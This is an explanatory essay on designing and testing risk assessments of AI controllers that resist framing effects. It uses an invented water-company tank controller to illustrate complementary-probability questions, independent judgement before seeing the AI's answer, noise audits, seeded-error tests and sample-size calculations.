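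Dividing the work still leaves the operator with too much to read. Computer-security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and cannot deal with 67% of them, according to figures from the security company Vectra AI cited in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026). At one minute per alert, reading them all would take about 75 hours of work a day.

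Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the number of alerts a person sees to how busy that person is. Their example is a sailor who monitors a submarine's computer network as well as its combat systems. The proposed system would estimate the sailor's workload from data the submarine already records, such as its depth, the number of nearby vessels and its recent manoeuvres. It would then choose one of four actions for each alert:

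1. Handle the alert automatically and keep a record.
2. Show the sailor the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning.
3. Ask the sailor to check all of the reasoning.
4. Send the alert to experts on shore, if the submarine can communicate.

The system would handle more low-value alerts itself when the sailor is busy, and show the sailor more when outside connections make an attack more likely. It would also give the sailor more to review during quiet periods, which should help preserve skill and so partly addresses Mitchell and colleagues' concern.

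Conklin and colleagues present this as a concept. Its central hypothesis, that such data can predict when people review alerts badly, is untested. They suggest that the concept might also suit industrial control. But in a power-grid control room, a storm can overload the operators and create unfamiliar faults at the same time. The AI would then hide more alerts just when its estimates of their importance were least reliable.

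Operators might become complacent, so one proposal is to keep every hidden alert for audit and regularly require people to review a sample. Suppose the system hides 1,000 alerts a day, one of which is serious, and a person reviews a random 2%. The reviewer would see 20 hidden alerts a day but find a serious one only about once every 50 days. Sampling can eventually show the company how often the system hides something important, but it would prevent very few of those mistakes.

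Neither side thinks it is enough to have a person approve every action. Some actions, such as balancing the load on a grid, happen too fast for approval, so a person has to set the limits in advance. The choice of shutdown threshold then matters more than any single approval, because if the overseer anchors on a poor threshold, the mistake is repeated every time the agent acts on it.

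## A risk assessment procedure that resists framing

Researchers have tested several ways to make judgements depend less on wording, but mostly one at a time and mostly outside engineering. The procedure below combines these remedies, and nobody has yet tried it as a whole.

1. Write each hazard as two complementary statements, with a numerical probability and a stated denominator.
2. Have assessors rate it alone, before they see the AI's answer or each other's.
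3. Get answers to both statements, from different assessors or at different times, and calculate how far the answers are from adding up to 1.
4. Put the hazard to the AI in both wordings and in one fixed form.
5. Send the case to review if the answers differ by more than a set margin.
6. Combine the estimates, then discuss them.
7. Record the reasons.

Suppose a water company wants an AI controller to run the pumps that fill a storage tank, using a sensor that measures the water level. If the sensor develops a fault, the controller should detect that the reading doesn't fit the flow through the pumps and flag the fault. If it misses the fault, the tank may overflow or run dry. The company will let the controller run unattended at night only if it misses no more than 50 sensor faults in 1,000. The numbers in this example are invented.

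### Writing the question

The question "How likely is the AI to miss a faulty sensor?" is too ambiguous for a risk assessment form. Some assessors will estimate the chance for a single fault and others for a whole year. If there are four faults a year and the AI misses 5% of them, the chance that it misses at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. An assessor who writes 5% and one who writes 19% may therefore agree. It is also unclear whether a fault that the AI flags after an hour counts as missed.

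The company writes two questions instead:

- Of 1,000 faults in the level sensor, how many will the controller fail to flag within ten minutes?
- Of 1,000 faults in the level sensor, how many will the controller flag within ten minutes?

Every fault belongs under exactly one of these, so the two answers should add up to 1,000.

Some assessors will dislike giving a number. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that intelligence analysts often avoid numerical estimates and prefer words. They also argue that scales with more distinctions can make forecasts more accurate, which counts against a matrix with five rows. *Improving Intelligence Analysis With Decision Science* (2015) concludes from the research that intelligence agencies' emphasis on verbal probabilities is ineffective, and recommends exploring numerical ones wherever feasible.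 An assessor who worries that one number sounds too certain can add a range.

Asking for "how many of 1,000" rather than a percentage has some support from an experiment by Murata and Nakamura, in which two groups of 40 people received differently worded versions of the same questions. One question described a politically active young woman and asked whether she was more probably a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second description can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 35 people chose it when the question asked about probability. Only five did when the question asked them to imagine 200 such women. An assessor makes the same mistake by rating "the sensor freezes during a storm" as more likely than "the sensor freezes".

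People also answered a question about a medical test correctly more often when it used frequencies, though much of the arithmetic was already done in that version. Frequencies didn't help with overconfidence. People who estimated how many of 20 quiz questions they had answered correctly were mostly overconfident, while people who stated their confidence as a percentage were mostly underconfident.

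Assessors may also need some training. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, taught 43 trainee analysts to draw frequency trees, which start with a round number of cases and split it into groups. Suppose 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. Of 1,000 women, ten have cancer and eight of them test positive, as do about 95 of the other 990. A woman who tests positive therefore has an 8 in 103 chance of having cancer, or just under 8%. In an earlier study that Mandel cites, 95 of 100 physicians gave answers roughly ten times too high.

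After the lesson, the analysts' probabilities for complementary statements came closer to adding up to 1. Mandel tested them immediately before and after, with no untrained group for comparison, so practice may account for some of the gain. But he cites earlier experiments in which the benefit of one session of an hour or two lasted between five weeks and three months. That would be little time to spend on training for a company that rates hazards every week.

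### Two answers from each assessor

Four assessors read the file on the controller without seeing each other's answers or the AI's. Assessors A and B estimate how many faults the controller will miss, while C and D estimate how many it will flag. Two weeks later, each assessor answers the other question.

| Assessor | Missed, per 1,000 | Flagged, per 1,000 | Missed, implied by the flagged answer | Incoherence |
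| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 940 | 60 | −0.04 |
| B | 40 | 900 | 100 | −0.06 |
| C | 50 | 950 | 50 | 0 |
| D | 30 | 850 | 150 | −0.12 |
| Average | 35 | 910 | 90 | −0.055 |

The last column applies a simple measure to the two probabilities:

incoherence = P(X) + P(not X) − 1

For A, this is 0.02 + 0.94 − 1 = −0.04. Zero means the two answers agree. A negative value means the assessor implied a higher risk when asked about flagged faults than when asked about missed ones. The average of −0.055 matters because it is the difference between missing 35 faults in 1,000 and missing 90, and the company's limit lies between them.

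The measure works badly for rare events. If an assessor says that a pipe has a 0.0001 chance of breaking and a 0.999 chance of holding, the incoherence is only −0.0009, yet the second answer implies ten times the risk of the first. Dividing the implied risk by the direct one works better for such events. In the table, this ratio is 90 divided by 35, or about 2.6. The company should also look at each assessor separately, because an incoherence of +0.1 from one person and −0.1 from another would average to zero.

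We should expect negative values from people. Mandel reports that most studies of complementary statements find sums below 1. The aviation assessors showed the same pattern on their five-point scale, where wording about success led them to give ratings that implied a higher risk.

The delay between the two questions matters because anyone who sees both together can subtract one answer from 1,000 to get the other. The answers will then agree even if the wording influenced the first one. In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked 50 British analysts for the probability that a detained man belonged to a friendly tribe in an invented region, and the probability that he belonged to a hostile one. The analysts gave both probabilities on the same page, and the sums averaged 0.98 in one group and 0.95 in the other, neither significantly different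 from 1. In *On avoiding framing effects in experienced decision makers*, Garcia-Retamero and Dhami (2013) used a very different task and left a week between the two wordings. Only 43% of the police officers who received the information as numbers made the same recommendation both times.

A company that can't wait two weeks can ask different people the two questions. In the first round, A and B gave an average of 30 missed faults, and C and D implied 100. But with so few people, C and D might just be more pessimistic than A and B. With the second round, the company can compare each assessor's two answers.

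### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer, such as asking for their own answer first. Siddique cites a 2021 finding by Buçinca and colleagues that such features significantly reduce over-reliance on AI. His own calculation for hazard lists also supports letting the engineer work first, but it relies on assumed inputs.

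Later experiments suggest that answering first gives only partial protection. The pathology staff and the West Point cadets made their own judgements before seeing the AI's, but still followed some of its wrong advice. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answer immediately, so we can't tell how much worse people would have done without answering first.

Having assessors answer before they see the AI's answer would produce a useful record, even if it changed nobody's mind. When assessor A writes down 20 and changes it to 60 after reading the AI's answer, the company can ask why. If A had seen the AI's answer at the start, the company would have no earlier number to compare. However, the AI then can't save the assessor any time on the first estimate, and saving time may be why the company bought it.

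### Asking the AI

The company asks a language model from a different supplier to assess the same hazard, so that the controller's maker isn't in effect assessing its own product. The model receives the file but not the assessors' numbers, because they might influence its answers. The company uses three versions of the question: one about missed faults, one about flagged faults, and a fixed form that requires both numbers in a set order. It asks each version five times in new conversations and averages the answers.

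| Version | Model's average answer | Missed faults per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed faults | 80 missed | 80 |
| Flagged faults | 950 flagged | 50 |
| Fixed form | 60 missed, 940 flagged | 60 |

The model's incoherence is 0.08 + 0.95 − 1 = +0.03, in the opposite direction from the assessors'. This difference is plausible because loss wording made models more cautious when they gave advice, although they did not estimate probabilities in that experiment. A company would have to test its own model to find the direction of its incoherence.

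The company takes its estimate from the fixed form and uses the other two versions to judge how far to trust it. If it used only the fixed form, the model would almost always give two numbers that add up to 1,000, and the company wouldn't learn that the estimate could be 50 or 80 depending on the question. When the company later asks for advice rather than an estimate, it can use the probability canonicalization that Zhang and colleagues tested, by writing the agreed probability into the prompt in one standard sentence.

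At fifteen answers per hazard, a list of 200 hazards requires 3,000 answers. Software can send the questions and do the arithmetic, so this step takes little staff time unless the answers are inconsistent.

### When to send a case to review

A margin has to allow for ordinary inconsistency in people's estimates. *How generalizable is good judgment?* describes a study in which family doctors estimated patients' survival in 45 cases, five of which they saw twice. The two estimates differed by 10% or less in 62% of the repeated cases, by 11% to 20% in 25%, and by more than 20% in 13%. If a plant's assessors were as variable, a margin of ten percentage points would send 38% of cases to review even if wording had no effect. The same margin would miss a difference between 35 and 90 in 1,000 for the level sensor.

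The water company therefore reviews a case if one wording implies more than twice the risk of the other, or if the two implied risks fall on opposite sides of its limit. The assessors' averages of 35 and 90 meet both conditions. The model's answers of 80 and 50 meet only the second.

Keeping the higher of the two risks, as Uyar and Paksoy suggest, raises the assessed risk even when wording has no effect. Here it would give 90 missed faults in 1,000 without a review. Suppose each rating on a five-point scale has a 60% chance of being right and a 20% chance each of being a point too high or a point too low. The table compares one rating with the higher of two independent ones.

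| Method | Rating too high | Rating too low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rating | 20% | 20% |
| Higher of two ratings | 36% | 4% |

The rule prevents most underrating and nearly doubles overrating. That may be worthwhile for a hazard that could kill someone, but a company that applies the rule to everything will spend money on harmless hazards and have less for dangerous ones. Uyar and Paksoy ask whether long-term use would lead to overprotection, but they have no data. A reasonable compromise is to use the higher rating while a case waits for review.

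The reviewer's job is to find out why the answers differ, not to choose between them. The assessors' written reasons explain part of the disagreement. A and C had pictured only a sensor that freezes at one reading, while B and D had also thought of one that drifts slowly away from the true level, which is harder to notice. The question referred only to "faults" and didn't specify which kinds. Of the last 50 faults in the maintenance log, 40 were frozen sensors and 10 were drifting ones.

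### Combining the estimates

Before the assessors meet, the company corrects their answers so that each pair adds up to 1. Mandel and colleagues use the smallest change that achieves this. For two complementary statements, it is the midpoint between the direct and the implied risk:

corrected P(X) = (P(X) + 1 − P(not X)) / 2

A's answers of 20 and 60 average 40, B's average 70, C's stay at 50, and D's average 90. The average of these four numbers is 62.5 missed faults in 1,000.

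The same method works for longer lists, such as the branches of a fault tree. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, someone assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to four mutually exclusive possibilities. These add up to 1.2, so the correction subtracts 0.05 from each.

The British analysts' ratings needed a lot of correction when the list of possibilities was longer. When the analysts rated how likely the man was to belong to each of four tribes, one of which had to be his, their ratings should have summed to 1, but the sums averaged 1.54 in one group and 1.77 in the other. Correcting the ratings cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15, a reduction of 35%. Averaging the corrected ratings of all 50 analysts cut it to 0.09, 61% below the original error.

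These gains are less impressive than they sound, because when the researchers ran the same correction on random numbers, the average error fell by 36%, from 0.33 to 0.21. The correct probabilities add up to 1, so removing the excess from almost any set of answers that adds up to far more will improve it. Averaging also reduced the error of random numbers about as much as the analysts' error. But as the groups got larger, averaging the analysts' answers increasingly put the four tribes in the right order of probability, which averaging random answers never did.

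We also can't tell from the study whether correction helps with paired questions such as "missed" and "flagged", because the analysts' answers to such pairs already added up to roughly 1. The true probabilities ranged from 0.08 to 0.46, so we don't know how well the correction works on rare events either. If two wordings imply risks of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the midpoint is 5.5 in 10,000, which is 5.5 times the lower figure but more than half the higher one. For the water company, a disagreement between wordings is probably more useful as a warning than as something to correct with a formula.

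A panel can be small. In the same study, adding a second analyst significantly raised the chance of a smaller error, and so did adding a third, but no single addition after that did.

### Weights and discussion

The company could give more weight to the more coherent assessors. Mandel and colleagues tried weights that shrink as a person's answers move further from a coherent set. With their formula, D would count for about two-thirds as much as C, and the average for the controller would fall from 62.5 to about 60. Such weights improved accuracy on general-knowledge questions in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, but were slightly less accurate than equal weights for the British analysts.

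Roger Cooke's method weights experts' judgments by their record on questions whose answers the organiser already knows. For each question, experts give a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Their judgments get more weight if about nine in ten of their ranges contain the true value and the ranges are narrow enough to be informative. The water company might ask how many of last year's sensor alarms were false, since the answer is in its log. The method rewards knowledge rather than just consistency, but someone has to find suitable questions. An expert on last year's alarms may also know little about a new AI controller.

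Other methods structure how people exchange views. In Delphi, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, often over several rounds. In IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts estimate alone, discuss their differences and then make a second private estimate. The organiser averages the second estimates. Both methods would fit here, because everyone gives an estimate before anyone can dominate the group.

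Discussion can reveal that people are answering different questions, even though, as the study of wildlife experts found, it may not bring them closer together. This was true of the water company's assessors, who now estimate the two kinds of fault separately, in private. On average, they expect the controller to miss 2% of frozen sensors and 25% of drifting ones.

| Kind of fault | Faults | Share missed | Missed faults |
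| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen reading | 800 | 2% | 16 |
| Slow drift | 200 | 25% | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 66 |

The total of 66 is close to the earlier average of 62.5, but it is more useful because the company can see that three-quarters of the missed faults come from drift. The total exceeds the limit of 50, so the controller can't yet run unattended. The company could add a float switch that stops the pumps when the water reaches a set height, whatever the sensor reads, and a second one that warns of a low level.

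The assessors see the model's answers only at this stage. Its estimate of 60 would barely change the average, so the company leaves it out. One of its reasons is more valuable, because it describes a hazard that none of the assessors had thought of. The plant's backup sensor uses the same power supply as the main sensor, so a fault in the supply could make both wrong in the same way. The company adds this to the list as a separate hazard.

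### Showing the result to the person who decides

The manager who approves the controller could still react differently to "misses 66 faults in 1,000" and "flags 934 faults in 1,000". Showing the figures as a picture may reduce this difference. Garcia-Retamero and Dhami tested this with 60 senior police officers, who had an average of 16 years' experience. The officers read about an invented technique for judging whether a known terror suspect was an imminent danger. One version said that the technique had correctly identified 91 in 100 suspects who went on to attack, and the other that it had missed 9 in 100. Half the officers received only the numbers, and the other half saw an icon array, a picture of 100 circles with nine in a different colour.

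| Officers who gave the same answer under both wordings | Numbers | Icon array |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating of the technique's accuracy | 37% | 90% |
| Whether to recommend it | 43% | 90% |

This is one of the largest effects of any remedy for framing among experienced professionals. Part of the effect might come from officers recognising the picture a week later. The researchers addressed this possibility in a pilot study of 64 students by comparing groups that had each seen a different wording first. Wording changed the students' ratings when they saw numbers but not when they saw pictures.

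The officers who saw pictures were also more confident, averaging 5.7 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.7. The study had no correct recommendation, so we can't tell whether this confidence was justified. The picture displayed a known number, so it can't help an assessor who still has to estimate one.

For the controller, the company can draw 100 circles and fill in seven. A risk of 1 in 100,000 would require too many circles to be practical.

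### Recording the reasons

The evidence is mixed on whether writing down reasons makes people less sensitive to wording. Murata and Nakamura gave people the disease problem and asked half of them to explain their choice. Preferences still reversed between the gain and loss wordings, but the gain wording left out the statement that the gamble might save nobody, so it wasn't a clean version of the problem. Garcia-Retamero and Dhami cite earlier studies, mostly with students, in which stating a rationale or listing advantages and disadvantages reduced the effect.

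The water company's records helped the reviewer discover that the assessors meant different things by "fault", which is a better reason for keeping records. Assessors should write their reasons before choosing a number, so that the reasons are less likely to be justifications added afterwards. The file should also show when each person first saw the AI's answer. As Siddique points out, a hazard analysis that engineers reasoned through can look identical to one where they merely accepted an AI's draft. An outside inspector can't tell which is which without a record of the order of events.

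### Could the procedure get in the way of expertise?

Intelligence agencies already have experience with a procedure meant to reduce bias, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). An analyst makes a table of hypotheses and evidence, scores how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, and then counts only the evidence against each one. A hypothesis with four strong points in its favour and one strong point against it can therefore lose to one with almost no support and one weak point against it.

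Mandel and colleagues had half of their 50 analysts use ACH after training and let the others work as they liked. The ACH group was better at recognising which clues were informative. But its average error was 0.26, against 0.21 for the other group, and its answers were somewhat less coherent, though neither of these last two differences was statistically significant. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) also found that ACH did not improve accuracy and made judgements less coherent. A second method, which took people through a probability calculation in parts, didn't improve accuracy either. Correcting and averaging the answers afterwards produced large gains.

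So the objection has some force, at least against procedures that tell people how to weigh evidence. The seven steps mostly leave that to the assessor. They change the question, the order in which people see information and the final arithmetic. The evidence against ACH also comes largely from beginners, since the British analysts averaged about 14 months' experience. How a procedure affects someone with 20 years at a plant is still an open question.

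The steps can also leave experts less time to apply their expertise. If each answer takes ten minutes, four assessors answering twice need 80 minutes per hazard, or about 267 hours for 200 hazards, before any reviews. A company could instead have two people rate every hazard once, one under each wording, and follow the full procedure only when either answer is near a limit or the harm would be severe. The first ratings would take about 67 hours, and putting 30 hazards through the full procedure would add 40 hours. This shortcut could miss a hazard that both people underrate, because it would never reach a panel.

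### A shorter version for urgent decisions

A control-room operator can't wait two weeks to answer the second question, but can still use some of the steps if the company does most of the work in advance.

| Step | In an urgent decision |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Complementary statements | Keep, with the wording written beforehand |
| 2. Judge alone first | Keep, as one spoken or typed sentence |
| 3. Both statements, apart in time | Drop |
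| 4. Both wordings and a fixed form for the AI | Keep only the fixed form, built into the software |
| 5. Review if answers differ | Replace with one quick independent check |
| 6. Combine, then discuss | Drop |
| 7. Record the reasons | Let the software log events, and write the reasons afterwards |

Suppose the tank's level has read 3.2 metres for 20 minutes while the pumps were running. The operator first says that she thinks the sensor has frozen. The screen shows the AI's view only after that, and always in the same form: "Sensor faulty: 30%. Sensor sound: 70%." They disagree, so she looks for evidence that would differ between the two explanations. Rereading the sensor won't help, but a colleague can check the gauge on the side of the tank. If nobody can get there in time, she stops the pumps, provided the tank holds enough water for the next hour and stopping is safe whichever view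 is right.

If several people are in the room, the supervisor should speak last, as some of the nuclear operators recommended. This takes a few seconds. Nobody has tested the short version of this procedure, and time pressure is likely to weaken it, since the pathology staff relied more on the AI when they had only ten seconds per image.

For decisions that are too fast even for this, the company can use the full procedure when it sets the controller's limits in advance.

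### Consistent answers can be wrong

Coherence is evidence of accuracy but doesn't guarantee it, in people or in AI models. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* found that people's coherence was related to their accuracy, and that correcting incoherent answers improved accuracy in every comparison.

The main danger is an error that everyone shares. Suppose the supplier tested the controller only on frozen sensors and reported that it missed 2% of faults. All four assessors and the language model read that report, and they all answer that the controller will miss 20 faults in 1,000 and flag 980, whichever question comes first. The incoherence is zero, no case goes to review, and 20 is well below the limit of 50. In use, the controller misses 66 faults in every 1,000, because a fifth of real faults involve drift, which the supplier did not test.

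None of the seven steps is certain to catch this. An assessor working alone might remember a sensor that drifted, which is one reason to choose assessors with different backgrounds and to let them think before they read the supplier's conclusions. If none of them does, the company needs evidence from outside the panel, such as a trial in which engineers deliberately make a sensor drift and count how often the controller detects it.

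## Testing whether the procedure works

A trial with a drifting sensor would test the controller, but the water company also needs to test its own assessment procedure. In a paired-wording test, similar assessors judge the same case worded in opposite ways. In a noise audit, all the assessors judge the same set of cases independently. In a seeded-error test, the company plants known errors in the AI's advice and counts how many the assessors catch.

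| Test | What it measures | Possible pass mark | What a pass cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paired wording | Gap between the wordings in the share who approve | Reliably under 10 percentage points | That the decision is right under either wording |
| Noise audit | How often two assessors reach different decisions | Fewer than 10% of pairs disagree | That the assessors don't share an error |
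| Seeded errors | Share of planted errors caught | Reliably above 90% | That assessors would catch other kinds of error |

The pass marks are only examples. The company should base its own on how much harm a wrong decision could do, and set them before it sees any results.

### How many people a paired-wording test needs

The company writes two versions of the file on the controller, one about the faults it misses and one about the faults it flags. It pairs assessors with similar jobs and experience, tosses a coin to decide who in each pair reads which version, and asks everyone whether the controller may run unattended at night.

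Suppose 50% would say yes after one version and 70% after the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly n people:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. For proportions of 0.5 and 0.7, the formula gives 90 people per group, and for 0.5 and 0.6 it gives 385, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power* uses a slightly stricter calculation and gives 95 and 389.

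Studies of professionals are rarely this large. The Turkish aviation study had about 25 people per wording, and the audit of nuclear officials had 13 in total. With 25 people per group, a yes-or-no test would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a real shift from 50% to 70% in the share answering yes.

The company also wants to know whether the procedure is better than its old form, so it has to compare the gap under the old form with the gap under the procedure. If the old form produces a 20-point gap and the procedure removes it, the company needs about 185 people in each of four groups to detect the improvement. A panel of four that discusses the case and reaches one decision counts as one result.

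### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

Suppose 13 of 25 assessors approve the controller after one version and 12 of 25 after the other. The gap of 4 percentage points is far from statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −24 to +32 points, so the result is also compatible with a large effect. The company therefore can't conclude that its assessors resist framing. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

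An equivalence test checks whether the gap is too small to matter. The company chooses a margin in advance, say 10 points in either direction. It then runs two tests, one to rule out a gap above +10 and one to rule out a gap below −10. The company passes only if it can rule out both. With a 5% significance level for each test, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends basing the margin on the smallest effect of interest.

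Chandramouli and Gernand used a 10-point margin and a stricter 95% interval for their AI models. They called a model "swayed" if its gap was at least 10 points and the interval excluded zero, "within threshold" if the whole interval lay inside the margin, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

A group of 198 students also received the scenarios and information cards. After they had read four cards, the gap was 6 points, with an interval from −6 to 17. The difference is not significant, but the result is inconclusive and does not show resistance. GPT-4.1's gap with four cards was 4 points, and the upper end of its interval was 9.4, so it narrowly passed.

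The number of passes depends heavily on the margin. Of the 24 combinations of model and card limit, none would pass with a 5-point margin, two pass with 10 points and six would pass with 15. A company that chose its margin after seeing the results could probably find one that let it pass.

The margin also has to suit the quantity being measured. A margin of ten percentage points may be reasonable for the share of assessors who approve, but it would be useless for the estimated risk, because the company's limit of 50 missed faults in 1,000 is only 5%.

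An equivalence test needs a large sample. If half the assessors approve and wording makes no difference, a test with a 10-point margin and 80% power needs about 430 people per group, or 525 with the stricter interval. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to clinical trials that use a similar margin, explains that researchers usually assume no true difference when they calculate the sample size. This assumption can be too optimistic. If wording shifts approvals by 5 points, which is still inside the margin, the number needed rises from 430 to about 1,230 per group.

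*Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis* (Saaibi Meléndez, Botero-Rodríguez and Rincón Rodríguez, 2023) points out that samples have to be larger when percentages are close to 50%, so easy cases need fewer people. If 90% of assessors approve, about 155 per group are enough. A company could therefore pass the test with fewer assessors by using only obvious cases. It should mostly use hazards near its limit, where wording is most likely to change the decision.

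### More cases and more sites

Few water companies have 1,050 assessors, but they can ask each one about several hazards. Suppose each person judges ten hazards, five in each wording, and chance decides which wording goes with which hazard. A lenient assessor is lenient under both wordings, so most of the level noise cancels out. The total number of people needed is roughly:

N = 2n(1 − r) / m

Here n is the number of people per group in a test with one case, m is the number of cases per person, and r is the correlation between one person's answers to different cases. With n = 525, r = 0.2 and m = 10, the test needs 84 people.

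Seven plants with 12 assessors each could run the test together. They would need to use the same cases and assign the wordings at random within each plant, so that a difference between plants would not be mistaken for an effect of wording. They should also report each plant's gap, because opposite shifts at two plants could average to zero. The formula assumes that wording affects every person and hazard about equally. If it doesn't, the test needs more people and more hazards.

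An AI model can answer thousands of times in a day, so it is easy to collect many answers about too few hazards. Suppose a model's wording gap varies from hazard to hazard with a standard deviation of 20 points, and its individual answers are as variable as coin tosses. The table shows three ways to allocate 8,000 runs. The standard error is the typical chance error in the average gap.

| Hazards | Runs of each hazard in each wording | Standard error, in points |
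| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1,000 | 10.1 |
| 40 | 100 | 3.4 |
| 400 | 10 | 1.5 |

With four hazards, even a million runs would leave the error at about 10 points, because repeating the test on those four doesn't show how the procedure handles others. Chandramouli and Gernand give the same warning about their own results, which came from four scenarios. Paraphrasing one valve problem 400 times would not solve this either. The company would also have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

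### Running a noise audit

A noise audit measures how often assessors disagree about the same case, so it doesn't require a second wording of the case or a known correct answer. Suppose 12 assessors judge the same hazard, and ten call it tolerable while two call it intolerable. Of the 66 possible pairs of assessors, 20 (30%) disagree. A single dissenter would make 11 pairs (17%) disagree, so the average disagreement rate across cases can be below 10% only if the assessors are unanimous on more than 40% of them.

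A single case gives a poor estimate of noise. If 12 people give numerical ratings of one case, the true spread could plausibly be from 0.7 to 1.7 times the spread of their ratings. Twenty cases would give a much better estimate, and repeating a few of them some weeks later would reveal occasion noise, which is the variation in one person's ratings of the same case at different times.

If assessors all copy the same AI answer, these audits will show no disagreement, even when the answer is wrong. The company should therefore compare the assessors' answers from before and after they see the AI's, both of which its procedure already records.

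### Planting errors in the AI's advice

Airports have long used a version of the seeded-error test on people. Threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one airport found 88% of these fictional threats. At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose performance falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

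To test how the assessor handles the AI's advice, the company would plant errors in it. It might change "inspect pump 7" to "pump 7 is sound" when the records clearly show a worn bearing. It should also plant false alarms, since an assessor who catches every fault the AI misses may still shut down healthy pumps on its advice. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, an experiment on an automated aid for finding mines, shows how to distinguish the effects of misses from those of false alarms. In one block of 100 trials the aid made 11 misses and six false alarms, and in another it made five misses and 12 false alarms, so it was right 83% of the time in both.

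People also make mistakes without AI, so the test needs to compare their errors with and without it. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormalities on their own and between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported that there was nothing to find. Most of those additional misses would not have happened without the wrong advice. Comparing each person's answers before and after the advice takes fewer resources. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* used this method and found that accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was wrong.

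Reviewers should also have time to develop ordinary trust in the tool. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, supposedly from an AI. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Radiologists would probably stop trusting a real tool that was wrong in 30% of cases, so the result does not apply directly to daily work.

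The instructions given to assessors also matter. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, starts from an independently verified answer, introduces one known error, and compares a neutral request with an explicit request to audit. A company could test its assessors the same way. If they catch errors only when told to look for them, a test that tells them to look measures an ability they may not use at work.

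### Classroom tests and real work

People are likely to do better when they know they are taking a test. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. The settings differed in other ways, but Evans and colleagues think the rarity of cancer in normal screening is the most likely explanation.

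Anyone who inserts errors into real work needs a safeguard to stop people from acting on them. The hospital kept the inserted cases out of its official records, and if a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on one, it told them the case was a test. A plant would need a similar safeguard to prevent the inserted advice from affecting the pumps.

Testing assessors with planted errors also takes a long time. If they catch all of 29 planted errors, the company can be 95% confident that they catch more than 90% of errors of that kind, because assessors who caught only 90% would have just under a 5% chance of catching all 29 (0.9²⁹). If the company plants one error in every 200 ratings to keep errors rare, it needs 5,800 ratings, which would take an engineer who reviews 20 a day more than a year. Ten engineers could finish in about six weeks, but the result would apply to the team as a whole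 rather than to any one engineer.

The planted errors can change how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had students look for a rare letter T among Ls. Adding trials that always contained a T helped them find the rare Ts in the other trials. When there were two possible targets, the benefit for each depended on how often the added trials contained it. A company that plants only frozen-sensor errors might therefore make its assessors better at finding those errors and learn little about how well they find drift.

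Making the fake errors realistic is also difficult. Screeners judged that 34% of the airport images had visible flaws or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. An assessor who learns to recognise fake errors can score well without checking the real advice.

### Scoring accuracy when accidents are rare

Neither the paired-wording test nor the noise audit measures accuracy. The company needs outcomes to measure that, and serious accidents provide very few. If a group of reactors runs for 1,000 reactor-years without core damage, we can be 95% confident only that the core damage frequency is below about 3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. This upper bound is about 30 times the common limit of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for existing plants.

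Component failures are much more frequent than major accidents, so estimates of them are easier to test. Suppose assessors' estimates imply four pump failures over 2,000 pump-years, and the maintenance log records 12. If the estimates were right and failures were independent, the chance of 12 or more would be about 1 in 1,000, so the estimates were almost certainly too low. But an assessor who is good at predicting pump failures may still be poor at predicting how a pump failure, a power cut and a tired operator combine.

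Near misses come closer to those combinations. The company could ask assessors how often the tank will come within 10 centimetres of overflowing, then check the level records. Automatic records are better for this than voluntary reports, because a fall in reports may only mean that people have stopped reporting.

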